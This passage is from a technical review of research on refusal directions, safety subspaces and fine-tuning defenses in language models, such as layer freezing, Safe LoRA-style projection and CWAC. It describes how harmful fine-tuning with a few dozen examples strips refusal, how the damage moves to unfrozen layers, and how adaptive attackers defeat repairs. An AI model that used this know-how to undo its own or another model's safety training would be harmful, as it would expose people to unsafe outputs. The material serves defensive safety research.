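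Weight steering and activation steering combine in the same way when the changes are small. Kunda and colleagues considered smooth procedures for merging weight updates in which each update keeps its own effect at small strengths. To first order, every such procedure adds the updates, and the resulting steering vectors also add. If an alignment update is roughly the sum of safety, helpfulness and style parts, the activation shift is roughly the sum of three corresponding shifts. The contrast used to find a refusal direction removes much of what these shifts have in common.

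Similar effects on behavior don't imply similar directions. Adila and colleagues analyzed a simplified model that learns a weight update $\delta W$ and an activation intervention $\delta h$ to correct the same errors. Early in training, their strongest singular vectors come from

$$\delta W \propto RF^{\top}, \qquad \delta h \propto RY^{\top}$$

where the columns of $R$ are the errors, those of $F$ are the inputs to the weight matrix, and those of $Y$ are the residual-stream vectors. The two learn the same subspace if the main singular vectors of these products coincide, but they need not.

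For example, suppose two training examples have errors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their inputs to the weight matrix are perpendicular, with lengths 10 and 1, and their stream vectors are also perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 10. The weight update then writes most strongly to (1, 0) and the intervention to (0, 1). The cosine between the update's top direction and the intervention's is 0, even though both correct the same two errors. The subspaces spanned by the top two directions of each are identical.

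### Why can two estimates disagree without either being wrong?

One explanation is that refusal relies partly on what a model learned before the training being studied. Weight differences and activation shifts leave out this earlier learning. Pan and colleagues give this as a reason the shift might lack a feature such as the recognition of toxic content. The explanation fits their own experiment especially well, because they started from a model that developers had already aligned. The shift shows how that model learned to refuse jailbreaks, while the probe could use anything the model had already learned about harm.

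Evidence from OLMo-2 fits this explanation. Labunets computed a refusal direction at each published stage of training. The base model refused little, and removing its direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts, and removing the direction reduced refusals. The reduction was larger after preference tuning and reinforcement learning, although the direction hardly changed. A weight difference that starts from the supervised model would therefore miss the effect of supervised fine-tuning, the step that first made the direction matter for refusal.

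Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, offer weaker evidence for the same view. They trained nine models to refuse, then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts. In eight of the models, the swap promoted refusal even at the first layer, which they take as a sign that concepts of harm come from pretraining. But a swap that early may mostly change the words in the model's input, in which case the result would be little evidence of where a concept was learned.

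A second source of disagreement is the difference between the directions that an update reads and those that it writes. Suppose harmful prompts have an average activation of (1, 0) before safety training and harmless ones (0, 0). Training then adds five times the first coordinate to the second:

$$W - I = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 5 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

After training, the harmful average becomes (1, 5) and the harmless average stays at (0, 0), so the refusal direction is (1, 5). Its cosine is 0.98 with the left singular vector, (0, 1), but only 0.20 with the right one, (1, 0). Pan and colleagues used right singular vectors, which are the directions that the shift reads from the old activations, so their low cosines are compatible with a shift that writes along the probe vector. Repeating the comparison with the left singular vectors would show whether it does.

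Jain and colleagues provide the best evidence that this distinction matters in practice. The weight update they studied responded to unsafe prompts through its right singular vectors and produced output in directions that the original matrix had barely used. Someone who looked only at the output would therefore find something new, even though the input activations already distinguished unsafe prompts.

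A refusal direction from one layer may also be a poor match for weights or neurons at another. Labunets found that the average change from refusal training matched the refusal direction best at layer 7, while the remaining variation overlapped most clearly at layer 15. When Feng and colleagues used a separate refusal direction for each layer, strongly aligned neurons were 4.1 to 6.5 times as common among the selected neurons as among random ones. The ratio fell to between 2.9 and 4.8 when they used the direction from layer 44 for the whole model, so a mismatch of layers hides some of the agreement but not all of it.

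Two perpendicular directions can also carry nearly the same information. In the earlier example, harmful and harmless prompts differ equally along two perpendicular axes. A classifier that uses either axis alone is right 99.9% of the time, so its accuracy can't show which axis the model uses. The results of Pan and colleagues support this explanation most directly, since components nearly perpendicular to the probe predicted refusal almost as well as the probe did.

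Other changes during training can hide real agreement between the estimates. Nakamura found that subtracting the average shift on harmless prompts brings the leading direction of the activation shift much closer to the refusal direction. Changes that alignment makes on all prompts are also the most likely explanation for the small share of refusal-related directions that Zhong and Raghunathan found in complete weight updates. Such changes can't explain the low cosines of Pan and colleagues as easily, because the fitted map puts a shift common to all prompts into the constant $b$, which the decomposition leaves out.

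Even after this subtraction, one direction is not sufficient everywhere. In Qwen, the cosine still varied between layers and peaked at 0.80. Removing the three leading directions of the template-matched shift ended only some of Qwen's refusals, and Nakamura had to remove 20 to end nearly all of them. A comparison limited to the first few directions can therefore miss much of the shift's effect on refusal.

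Different training methods can produce different refusal directions from the same base model. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on example answers, on answers that first reason about safety, and with ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. All three methods made the models safer. In Gemma, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 72.1% in the base model to 31.0%, 7.9% and 0.0%, respectively. But in all three models, the refusal directions moved away from the base model's and from each other. The directions from example answers and ORPO stayed the most alike, though their cosine similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in Gemma's later layers.

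The components that affected refusal changed too. In Llama, the largest effect after training on example answers came from an attention head at layer 30, which worked against refusal. After training with safety reasoning, the largest effect came from the MLP at layer 31. A neuron score restricted to MLPs would therefore suit the second model better than the first. ORPO used a different selection of the training data, so the training method may not explain all the differences. Even so, a weight difference from one model and a refusal direction from another could disagree because the models learned to refuse in different ways, so a fair comparison has to take both from the same training run.

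## Do the located directions serve safety alone?

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the directions that alignment changes most matter for safety alone or for whatever a model learns. They used Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. They define a safety subspace of the weights as one that contains most of each update that strengthens or undoes safety and barely overlaps with updates unrelated to safety. They ran three experiments on weights and one on activations, and concluded that none of the linear subspaces they examined serves safety alone.

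### Keeping the part of an update inside the subspace

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 unsafe question-and-answer pairs. They projected each fine-tuning update onto the top $k$ left singular vectors of the alignment update and added only the projected part to the aligned model. They measured the resulting model's usefulness by its accuracy on GSM8K, and its harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini rate its answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

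Each test had two controls. One used $k$ singular vectors picked at random from the alignment update's full set, and the other used the top $k$ singular vectors of a random matrix. Ponkshe and colleagues also measured the energy-kept ratio, the share of an update's squared size that survives the projection:

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta_T) = \frac{\lVert P_k\,\Delta_T\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta_T\rVert_F^2}$$

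Here $\Delta_T$ is the fine-tuning update. A random subspace keeps a share of about $k/M$, where $M$ is the number of output dimensions, so half the directions of a square matrix would keep about 50%. For both the math update and the harmful one, the measured ratio rose linearly with $k$, and the alignment update's top directions kept no more than the controls did. Measured by size, harmful fine-tuning is therefore no more concentrated in the alignment subspace than math training is.

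The effect on behavior did depend on the choice of directions. In Llama-2 7B, full harmful fine-tuning raised the harm score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the part of the update in the top half of the alignment directions raised it to 2.61. The second increase is 52% of the first, or (2.61 − 1.74)/(3.41 − 1.74). The table gives this share for the five aligned models, calculated from the published scores, with the controls in the order described above.

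| Model | Added harm, top half | Added harm, two controls | Added math accuracy, top half | Added math accuracy, two controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 69% | 43%, 35% | 57% | 43%, 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 49% | 22%, 28% | 36% | 27%, 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 28%, 22% | 29% | 0%, 14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56% | 45%, 43% | 52% | 43%, 39% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 21%, 25% | 60% | 50%, 50% |

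The top half did better than both controls in every row. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful training alike. They think any weight change along them has a large effect, and that the directions have no special connection to safety.

"Alike" describes Llama 3.2 1B well but not Llama-2 7B, where the top half had more than twice the harmful effect of random directions but only about a fifth more of the useful effect. The published math accuracies are rounded to two digits (20% before math training, 30% after it, 26% with the top half and 25% with either control), so the top half's advantage on math could be anywhere from 0 to 22 percentage points of the gain from training. Its advantage on harm is at least 27 points over either control, so rounding can't account for the difference. The math advantage may not be real, since a one-point difference in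 accuracy is within sampling error on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions.

Harm might simply respond less evenly than math accuracy to the size of an update. One can correct for this by finding how many random directions would have the same effect. For harm in Llama-2 7B, the top half had about the same effect as three quarters of the random directions (2.61 compared with 2.57 and 2.63). For math, it had the same effect as between half and two thirds of them. The alignment subspace in this model therefore seems to matter somewhat more for undoing safety than for learning math, though far from exclusively. Each condition had only one training run, so the evidence for either conclusion is weak.

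Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the experiment with their narrower safety-tuning update. This should be the fairer test, but the tuning didn't make the models very safe. It lowered Llama-2 7B's harm score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned version scored 1.74. It lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score from 4.13 to 3.41, compared with 2.80 for the aligned version. A subspace taken from an update that produced so little safety provides little evidence about where safety is.

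### Removing the subspace from a mixed update

The second experiment is closer to what a company might face. The researchers mixed 20% harmful examples into the math data, fine-tuned on the mixture, and removed the part of the update in the top alignment directions. If harm were concentrated there, the harm score should have fallen faster than math accuracy. They report that the two fell together. They also report that, compared with removing random directions, removing the top ones reduced accuracy faster and harm at about the same rate.

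The published table for this experiment doesn't fit that description. Its caption describes keeping the subspace, and both scores rise toward those of the fully fine-tuned model as $k$ grows, as they would if it were kept. If the subspace was kept, the choice of directions made almost no difference to harm in Llama-2 7B at half rank, where the top half scored 2.15 and the controls 2.09 and 2.15. In Qwen 2.5 3B, however, the top half retained 42% of the added harm, compared with 29% and 19% for the controls, and 33% of the added math accuracy, compared with 25% for both controls. The claim that harm and usefulness always fall together is therefore less well supported than the text implies.

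Other checks support the experimental results. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores barely moved under any projection, and the models wrongly refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts, so the projections hadn't damaged the models generally or made them refuse everything. The researchers also restricted the projection to one layer at a time, for ten layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and found no layer where safety and math separated. The weight results also held when the researchers did their own alignment of Llama 3.2 1B using direct preference optimization, a common form of preference tuning.

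### Comparing the updates with each other

A safety subspace may exist without coinciding with the top alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the main directions of three updates overlap: alignment, harmful fine-tuning and math fine-tuning. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so they should share the most directions. All three pairs overlapped more than chance, but the harmful and math updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. When the safety-tuning update replaced the alignment update, safety tuning and math overlapped most.

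This is the best evidence in the study that these updates share their main directions. The setup may explain part of the first ranking, though, because the harmful and math updates both start from the same aligned model and use the same training settings, while the alignment update starts from the base model and comes from a developer's much longer training. That difference wouldn't explain why math is the closest match to safety tuning, which also starts from the base model.

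A ranking of overlaps also can't rule out a small safety subspace. Suppose each update has ten main directions, and the harmful update shares seven with the math update and the other three with the alignment update. The overlaps are then 0.7 and 0.3. The math update is the closer match, but three directions still belong only to the two updates that affect safety. Finding those three would require first removing the directions shared with the math update, much as Wei and colleagues subtracted weights that ordinary tasks also need.

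The measure also does not depend on sign. Ponkshe and colleagues reversed the sign of the alignment update to represent a loss of alignment, but this did not change the overlap, because an update and its negative span the same subspace.

### Overlapping activations can still be separable

In the fourth experiment, which compared activations, the researchers gave the models 5,000 math problems from the MATH dataset, 5,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails and 5,000 toxic statements from ToxiGen. They recorded the residual stream at the last token the model generated, found the main directions of each set, and measured the overlap between sets. Math and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some cases more than the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. The results were similar for tokens earlier in the answer, and when harmless prompts from a refusal dataset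 replaced the math problems. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that models have no distinct region of activation space for harmful prompts.

The overlap can't support so broad a conclusion, because two groups can span the same directions and still be easy to tell apart. If the activations of a group have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the main directions of the uncentered activations are the eigenvectors of

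$$\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_t x_t x_t^{\top} \approx \Sigma + \mu\mu^{\top}$$

Replacing $\mu$ with $-\mu$ leaves this matrix unchanged. Two clusters on opposite sides of the origin can therefore have identical main directions.

For example, suppose activations vary along only three axes of a 4,096-dimensional stream. Harmful prompts average 3 on the first axis and harmless prompts −3, while both average 0 on the others:

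| Axis | Variance within each group | Mean, harmful | Mean, harmless | Mean square in either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The two groups have the same mean squares, so their overlap is 1 however many directions are compared, while the chance level for three directions is 0.0007. Yet if the activations are normally distributed, the sign of the first coordinate classifies 99.9% of prompts correctly, and the difference in means, (6, 0, 0), lies exactly along that axis. Centering each group first would not help, because the groups also have the same variances. It would make the comparison worse, because the axis that separates the groups would then have the least variance of the three, and keeping only the top two directions would omit it.

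A large average shared by all prompts has much the same effect as clusters sitting exactly opposite each other, which real clusters don't do. If both groups also average 30 on a fourth axis, their means point only 11° apart, an overlap of 0.96, yet the groups remain just as easy to separate. Ponkshe and colleagues don't mention centering, so their strongest direction in each set may largely reflect such a shared average.

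Their results also suggest that the measure is too coarse. Competition math and toxic statements differ in subject, vocabulary and form, and any model that can answer both must represent the difference somehow. If the overlap between math and toxic statements can exceed the overlap between two harmful sets, a high overlap can't show that a model fails to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

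Cao and colleagues measured such a distinction with their frozen probes. Where benign fine-tuning weakened refusal, activations at the last token of the request moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the averages for harmful and harmless requests, and by as much as 1.5 times. But the gap between the two groups along the probe's fixed direction, relative to their spread, stayed between 97% and 113% of its original size in all 138 fine-tuned models. With its original threshold, the probe remained at least 97.7% accurate.

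Cao and colleagues also included a control, which a claim about safety alone requires. They froze a second probe, for whether a request was longer than usual, and applied it at the last token before the answer. This length probe kept a median 72% of its separation where refusal held and 58% where it weakened, so fine-tuning disturbs more than harmfulness information at that token. But the harmfulness probe kept 87% where refusal held and 38% where it weakened, so it followed the loss of refusal much more closely than a general disturbance would explain.

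Researchers can ensure that a decomposition captures the direction between the clusters. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a study of guard models, which classify requests as harmful or benign, multiplies the difference between the harmful and benign averages by five before decomposing the activations, so that this difference dominates the top singular values. The resulting subspace therefore contains the difference in means, which a subspace computed from each group alone might not.

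### What does "not linearly distinct" mean?

Ponkshe and colleagues say that their results are compatible with the success of activation steering. They accept that adding or removing a direction in a particular model can control refusal, which they call "local linear controllability". They dispute the stronger claim that a model has a stable, low-dimensional subspace that encodes only safety and can be edited without affecting what the model has learned. They argue that defenses such as Safe LoRA depend on this stronger claim.

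This distinction is sound. For example, removing the refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores in all 13 models of the original study. But their conclusion also makes the stronger claim that safety alignment "is not linearly separable in LLMs". This claim conflicts with the measurements of Cao and colleagues if it refers to prompts, but it fits most of the evidence from the first three experiments if it refers to weight updates. Those experiments tested a limited set of subspaces, however.

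The study also never measures the overlap between its weight subspaces and its activation subspaces. It finds shared directions in each, but that doesn't show that they are the same directions. Ponkshe and colleagues could have measured how much of a refusal direction lies in the span of the alignment update's write directions, with a direction from an unrelated contrast as a control. As far as we know without that test, the alignment subspace could contain the refusal direction along with many unrelated ones, or it could contain almost none of the refusal direction.

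### The case for a usable safety subspace

Several studies from 2026 nevertheless report using low-rank safety subspaces successfully. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that gradients from safety examples lie in a low-rank subspace, while those from ordinary tasks span a much broader one. The two sets of gradients were often negatively correlated, so a step that improved the task would weaken refusal. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with safety. They report that SPF maintained performance on the new task and recovered nearly all of the original safety.

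A small example shows why removing the harmful part of an update could affect the new task so little. Suppose a step of (0, 1) would strengthen refusal and training on math examples would produce a step of (3, −0.2). The negative second number means the math step would weaken refusal. Setting it to zero leaves (3, 0), which has 99.6% of the original squared length, so math training proceeds almost as before. This works even if other tasks also use the second axis, because the effect on the new task depends on how much it needs to move along that axis in the harmful direction.

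*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, gives more detailed numbers. The top 20 singular values of the safety gradient accounted for 86% of its squared size in Llama-2 and 95% in Qwen 2.5. After training on a mixture of database queries and 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 96.7% of harmful requests. Further training on a single refusal reduced this to 0%, while the score on the database task fell only from 97.3 to 97.1. In Mistral-7B, the same treatment reduced compliance from 98.2% to 17.0%, below the original model's 23.6%.

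The recovery is impressive, but the low rank is weak evidence that safety is special. A gradient for one weight matrix is a sum with one term per token, so a 50-token example gives a gradient of rank 50 at most, whether it is a refusal or a math problem. *Safety at One Shot* gives no corresponding figures for gradients from ordinary tasks. The gradient from one refusal overlapped with the average gradient over 256 refusals by 0.75 to 0.94, but the study gives no chance level. The chance level could be high, because the average gradient can have many more directions than the gradient from one refusal.

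Guo and colleagues did include a control. They collected gradients from 100 refusals and 100 science questions and computed the empirical Fisher matrix for each set, which is the average of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. Safety gradients were therefore more concentrated than science gradients in this comparison. But the measurements were taken before alignment, so they describe what learning to refuse would involve, not where safety is located in a trained model. Refusals also share stock phrases, which would make their gradients more alike.

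Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the benign examples with the most gradient conflict, those with the least, and a random selection, and all three sets broke refusal to a comparable degree. This also complicates the explanation behind SPF, because if gradient conflict were the main cause of lost refusals, the low-conflict examples should have done much less damage. Removing conflicts may still help, but they can't be the only reason that benign fine-tuning weakens refusal.

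*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) extracted refusal subspaces in Llama-2-7B-Chat from gradients on harmful prompts from several sources. Its method for reducing mistaken refusals performed consistently across those sources. Dependence on one dataset is therefore less of a worry here than for some neuron scores, but similar performance doesn't show that the subspaces were the same.

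### Are the two sides testing the same claim?

Ponkshe and colleagues' findings mostly don't conflict with those of the gradient studies, because the two address different questions. Ponkshe and colleagues test whether the directions that alignment changed most are exclusive to safety. The gradient studies test whether a few directions are enough to preserve or restore refusal with acceptable side effects. Directions can be enough for this even if they also serve other behaviors.

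If the directions for math and refusal were completely separate, math training would not weaken refusal, at least to first order. The conflicts that Zhang, Hu and colleagues found therefore require the same overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues count as evidence against a safety subspace.

Ponkshe and colleagues and Perin and colleagues also tested different numbers of directions. In Llama-2 7B, the smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested had about 40 directions for a square matrix, 1% of the possible number. Keeping only the part of the harmful update in that subspace raised the harm score from 1.74 to 1.81, 4% of the full update's effect. The projection had discarded about 99% of the update's squared size, so this result doesn't show that the 40 directions are unimportant for safety. Perin and colleagues, by contrast, added the top six directions of an alignment update to a base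 model and nearly matched the aligned model's refusals.

Some work makes the claim that Ponkshe and colleagues reject. *LSSF* describes safety directions as isolated and distinct from those of general capabilities. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* divides a model's weights into safety-relevant and safety-irrelevant components, using a decomposition that accounts for the inputs. Such a division is always mathematically possible, so it isn't evidence that the components are separate in the model. Testing that would require measuring how much ordinary tasks depend on the components labeled safety-relevant.

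Kim and colleagues came closest to such a test. Their method rewrites Llama-2's weights in new coordinates and protects 10% of the resulting coefficients. They compared these with the 10% that the same rule selects from the original weights, measuring the share of squared activation that each set covered on new examples. In the original weights, the selected coefficients covered 32% for safety examples and 29% for math problems, a ratio of 1.12. After the rewriting, they covered 53% and 36%, a ratio of 1.48. How entangled safety appears therefore depends partly on the coordinates. Even in the new coordinates, the protected coefficients covered more than a third of the squared activation on math problems, and Kim and colleagues don't claim a complete separation.

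## Does protecting a located region keep a model safe?

Researchers who edit facts in language models ran into a version of this problem first. Causal tracing locates a stored fact by corrupting part of a prompt, restoring the original activations at one layer, and checking whether the right answer comes back. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where tracing locates a fact is not the layer where an edit works best. Earlier studies had validated their localizations by editing the located component and checking that the behavior changed. Hase and colleagues pointed out that this test doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization is stronger, whether editing there is necessary, or whether editing elsewhere would work better.

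Defending a model is harder than editing it. Someone editing a model needs only one place where a change works, but freezing a region protects the model only if training the rest of it cannot remove refusal.

### Finding the depth where refusal returns

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested this on six chat models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with LoRA on up to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then ran the original and damaged models on the same text and replaced the damaged model's residual stream at one layer with the original's, for the prompt and every answer token.

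Refusal returned abruptly as the swap moved to deeper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B trained on 100 harmful examples, a swap at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of requests. A swap at layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91% across three training runs, close to the original model's refusal rate of 92% to 96%. Lee and colleagues call the shallowest measured layer that gives at least half the maximum recovery the transition depth. All six models had one, and it usually stayed within a few layers across training runs. The stream's content also mattered, since a stream taken from a harmless prompt restored refusal on at most 10% of requests.

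They also trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.907 to 0.944 in three base models with no alignment training and 0.946 to 0.976 in the aligned versions. A classifier that only counted words scored about 0.84. Most of what a probe detects therefore comes from pretraining, so a probe that still works after fine-tuning is weak evidence that anything from alignment has survived.

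After harmful fine-tuning, the probes still usually ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. But the training had shifted their scores, so with the original thresholds they were at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 tests. In Cao and colleagues' benign fine-tuning runs, the original threshold still worked at the end of the request.

### Freezing the located layers

Lee and colleagues next froze every layer up to the transition depth and repeated the harmful training in the remaining layers. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was fluent and contained a stock refusal phrase. They classified unsafe answers with Llama-Guard. The table gives ranges over three training runs with 100 harmful examples.

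| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal: original model | Refusal: located layers frozen | Unsafe: nothing frozen | Unsafe: located layers frozen | Unsafe: other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
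| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing the located layers did not improve refusal by this count, but it reduced unsafe answers in all six models. In most of them, freezing other layers reduced unsafe answers little or not at all. The two scores differ because models trained with the located layers frozen often gave harmless answers that weren't standard refusals. Such answers rose from 7% to 30% of the total, and two thirds of them contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when one model was asked for a program to steal company data, it repeated the request and added that this was illegal and unethical.

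The refusal figures alone therefore make the defense look worse than it was. The located layers matter for safety, but protecting them was far from enough to keep the models safe. Even in OLMo-2-13B, where freezing helped most, 23% to 63% of answers were unsafe, compared with none from the original model.

### Where the damage went

When Lee and colleagues repeated the swaps on the models trained with frozen layers, the transition had moved. In Llama it went from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, about ten layers above the frozen layers. In the other five models it was two to nine layers above them. Freezing only Llama's first six layers, which left layer 15 trainable, didn't move the transition.

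In Llama, unrestricted training evidently did its decisive damage at layer 15. It also changed the upper layers, but the model still refused when it received the original stream at layer 15. With the lower layers frozen, the same training could still end refusal by changing only the upper layers. In the most restricted of these runs, the average change per trainable matrix was 1.57 times as large as in unrestricted training.

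Harmful training reduced refusal rates to between 0% and 32% in all six models even when it was confined to the first four layers, so freezing only a block of middle layers leaves a model vulnerable. Training confined to the last four layers ended most refusals in every model except OLMo-2-13B. With only its last layer trainable, OLMo-2-13B still refused 90% to 96% of requests and gave no unsafe answers. Freezing nearly the whole model can therefore work, but it limits the model's ability to learn a new task.

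### Why earlier results on freezing conflict

Freezing the located layers protected models against small amounts of harmful data. After training on five harmful examples, Llama still refused 91% to 96% of requests with those layers frozen, compared with 16% to 24% with other layers frozen and 0% to 5% with nothing frozen. Llama's protection held at ten examples but was gone by 25. At 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B was still protected, and Tulu and Qwen were partly protected.

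A company that fine-tunes on its own data is more likely to have a few harmful examples mixed in by accident. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, Llama with frozen layers refused 74% to 92% of requests and still learned the new task. With 15, it refused 8% to 14%. Freezing can therefore protect against a few accidental harmful examples, but an attacker can defeat it by adding more.

This helps explain a disagreement in earlier work. The original SafeLayer study and Zhao and colleagues both reported that freezing the regions they had located preserved safety during fine-tuning. SafeLayer's tests used ordinary instructions or data with hidden triggers. Lee and colleagues froze the published SafeLayer layers in four models and trained the models on 100 harmful examples, after which refusal rates were between 0% and 19%. Freezing an equally wide block of higher layers generally preserved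 refusal about as well.

Wei and colleagues had found that freezing failed even with harmless data. They froze the weights that scored highest for safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca. With ten training examples, the attack success rate was 53% with nothing frozen and 52% with 9.6% of the weights frozen. With larger training sets, it was above 90% either way. Freezing helped only when there were ten examples and more than half of the weights were frozen. The kind of data can't explain this failure, but the kind of region may. Freezing scattered weights leaves some trainable weights in every layer, whereas freezing a block of layers leaves none in that block.

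Wei and colleagues suspected that training creates a pathway that bypasses the frozen weights. Poppi, Yong and colleagues tested this idea in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024). They located the parameters through which harmful fine-tuning had made a model unsafe, froze them in the original model, and repeated the training. They then searched the newly trained model and found another set of parameters that could produce about as many harmful answers as the first. Poppi and colleagues take this as proof of alternative pathways. The result is strong evidence that more than one set of parameters could produce the harmful behavior, and it matches the move to higher layers in Llama.

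### Does projection do more than shrink an update?

Lee and colleagues also ran a control that earlier tests of Safe LoRA lacked. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples, then projected each matrix's update with a matrix built from the alignment update. Separately, they shrank the unprojected update to the same size as the projected one. If the alignment directions matter, projection should restore more refusal than shrinking.

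The first two columns below show ordinary harmful training runs that differed in length and in which matrices could change. The last two show attackers who shaped their updates to survive a different defense, which removes the strongest singular directions.

| Treatment of the update | Longer training, all matrices | Shorter training, attention only | First adaptive attacker | Second adaptive attacker |
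|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 88–96% | 80–94% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Shrinking to the same size | 48–78% | 28–70% | 94–98% | 92–94% |

Each figure is the share of harmful requests refused. Shrinking alone produced much of the recovery after ordinary training, but projection clearly added to it. This is some of the better evidence that alignment directions have a particular connection to refusal. For the adaptive attackers, the choice of directions made no difference.

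Projection also shrank the update to only 8% to 17% of its original size. Projecting fewer matrices, with a threshold of 0.5, restored refusal on at most 4% of requests after ordinary training. All the training data were harmful, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model could still learn a useful task under the version that worked.

Another repair removed the two strongest singular directions of each matrix's harmful update. After short training that changed only attention modules, this restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models. Removing two random directions never restored more than 26%, but this isn't a fair control because the random directions carried less of the update. On Llama, refusal after the repair averaged only 34% when longer training had changed every matrix, and it was 0% when an attacker spread the update over more directions.

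From these failures Lee and colleagues derive five checks for any defense based on a located region:

- Researchers should test the defense against an attacker who knows how it works.
- They should report how much harmful data it withstands and where it fails.
- They should count mistaken refusals. Adding the refusal direction back to a damaged Qwen model restored refusal to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.
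- The defense should beat a control of matching size, such as the shrunken update.
- The defender should have a warning sign that can be measured in practice. A detector based on singular values flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

Every attack in the study used at most 100 harmful examples, all from the same collection, and the adaptive attacks on weight repairs were tested only on Llama. The finding that the damage moves has broader support, since the transition lay above the frozen layers in all six models.

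### Constraining weights and activations together

If fine-tuning can get around one constraint, a natural response is to add another in a different space, as Peng and colleagues do with coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC).

The weight constraint is the condition described earlier, $\Delta W X \approx 0$, where $X$ holds a matrix's inputs on harmful prompts. It applies only to the MLP down matrices in intermediate layers. To enforce it, the method finds the eigenvectors of $XX^{\top}$ with eigenvalues near zero. These are input directions that the harmful prompts hardly use. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, every training update becomes

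$$\Delta W \leftarrow \Delta W\,\Pi, \qquad \Pi = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$$

Suppose harmful prompts always give a layer inputs along (0, 1). The projection then lets training change only the first column of the matrix. The layer can learn a new response to other inputs, while its response to those prompts stays the same.

The activation constraint uses a sparse autoencoder trained on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refuses. Peng and colleagues select the 100 features most closely tied to refusal and record their values $z^{\text{baseline}}$ on harmful prompts before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, a penalty discourages those values from changing:

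$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\lVert z_b^{\text{current}} - z_b^{\text{baseline}}\rVert^2$$

where $B$ is the number of harmful prompts in a batch.

Four chat models were fine-tuned on benign data for sentiment, news topics and math problems. Averaged over the three tasks, ordinary fine-tuning left 42% to 66% of answers to harmful requests unsafe, depending on the model. The range was 18% to 34% with AsFT and 10% to 24% with CWAC. Average task accuracy was about the same with CWAC as with ordinary fine-tuning. The SafeLayer defense lowered the share of unsafe answers from 52% to 25% in Llama-2 and from 66% to 20% in Llama-3, which fits the view that freezing works better when the fine-tuning data is benign.

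CWAC also protected less well as the share of harmful data grew. When Llama-2 was trained on the sentiment task with CWAC, 10.5% of its answers were unsafe with 5% harmful examples and 30.8% with half harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixes, 72.7% and 82.0% were unsafe. Peng and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the constraints. Some of their task scores are surprisingly high. Llama-2-7B solved 71% of GSM8K problems after ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, while Ponkshe and colleagues reached only 30% with 20,000.

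### Are weight constraints insufficient in principle?

Peng and colleagues argue that neither kind of constraint can be enough alone. They start from the earlier one-layer approximation, in which the output changes by $W_0\Delta h + \Delta W h_0$, and call the two terms independent sources of lost safety. Even if $\Delta W$ is nearly zero, they argue, the activations can shift and the model can produce harmful answers through another path.

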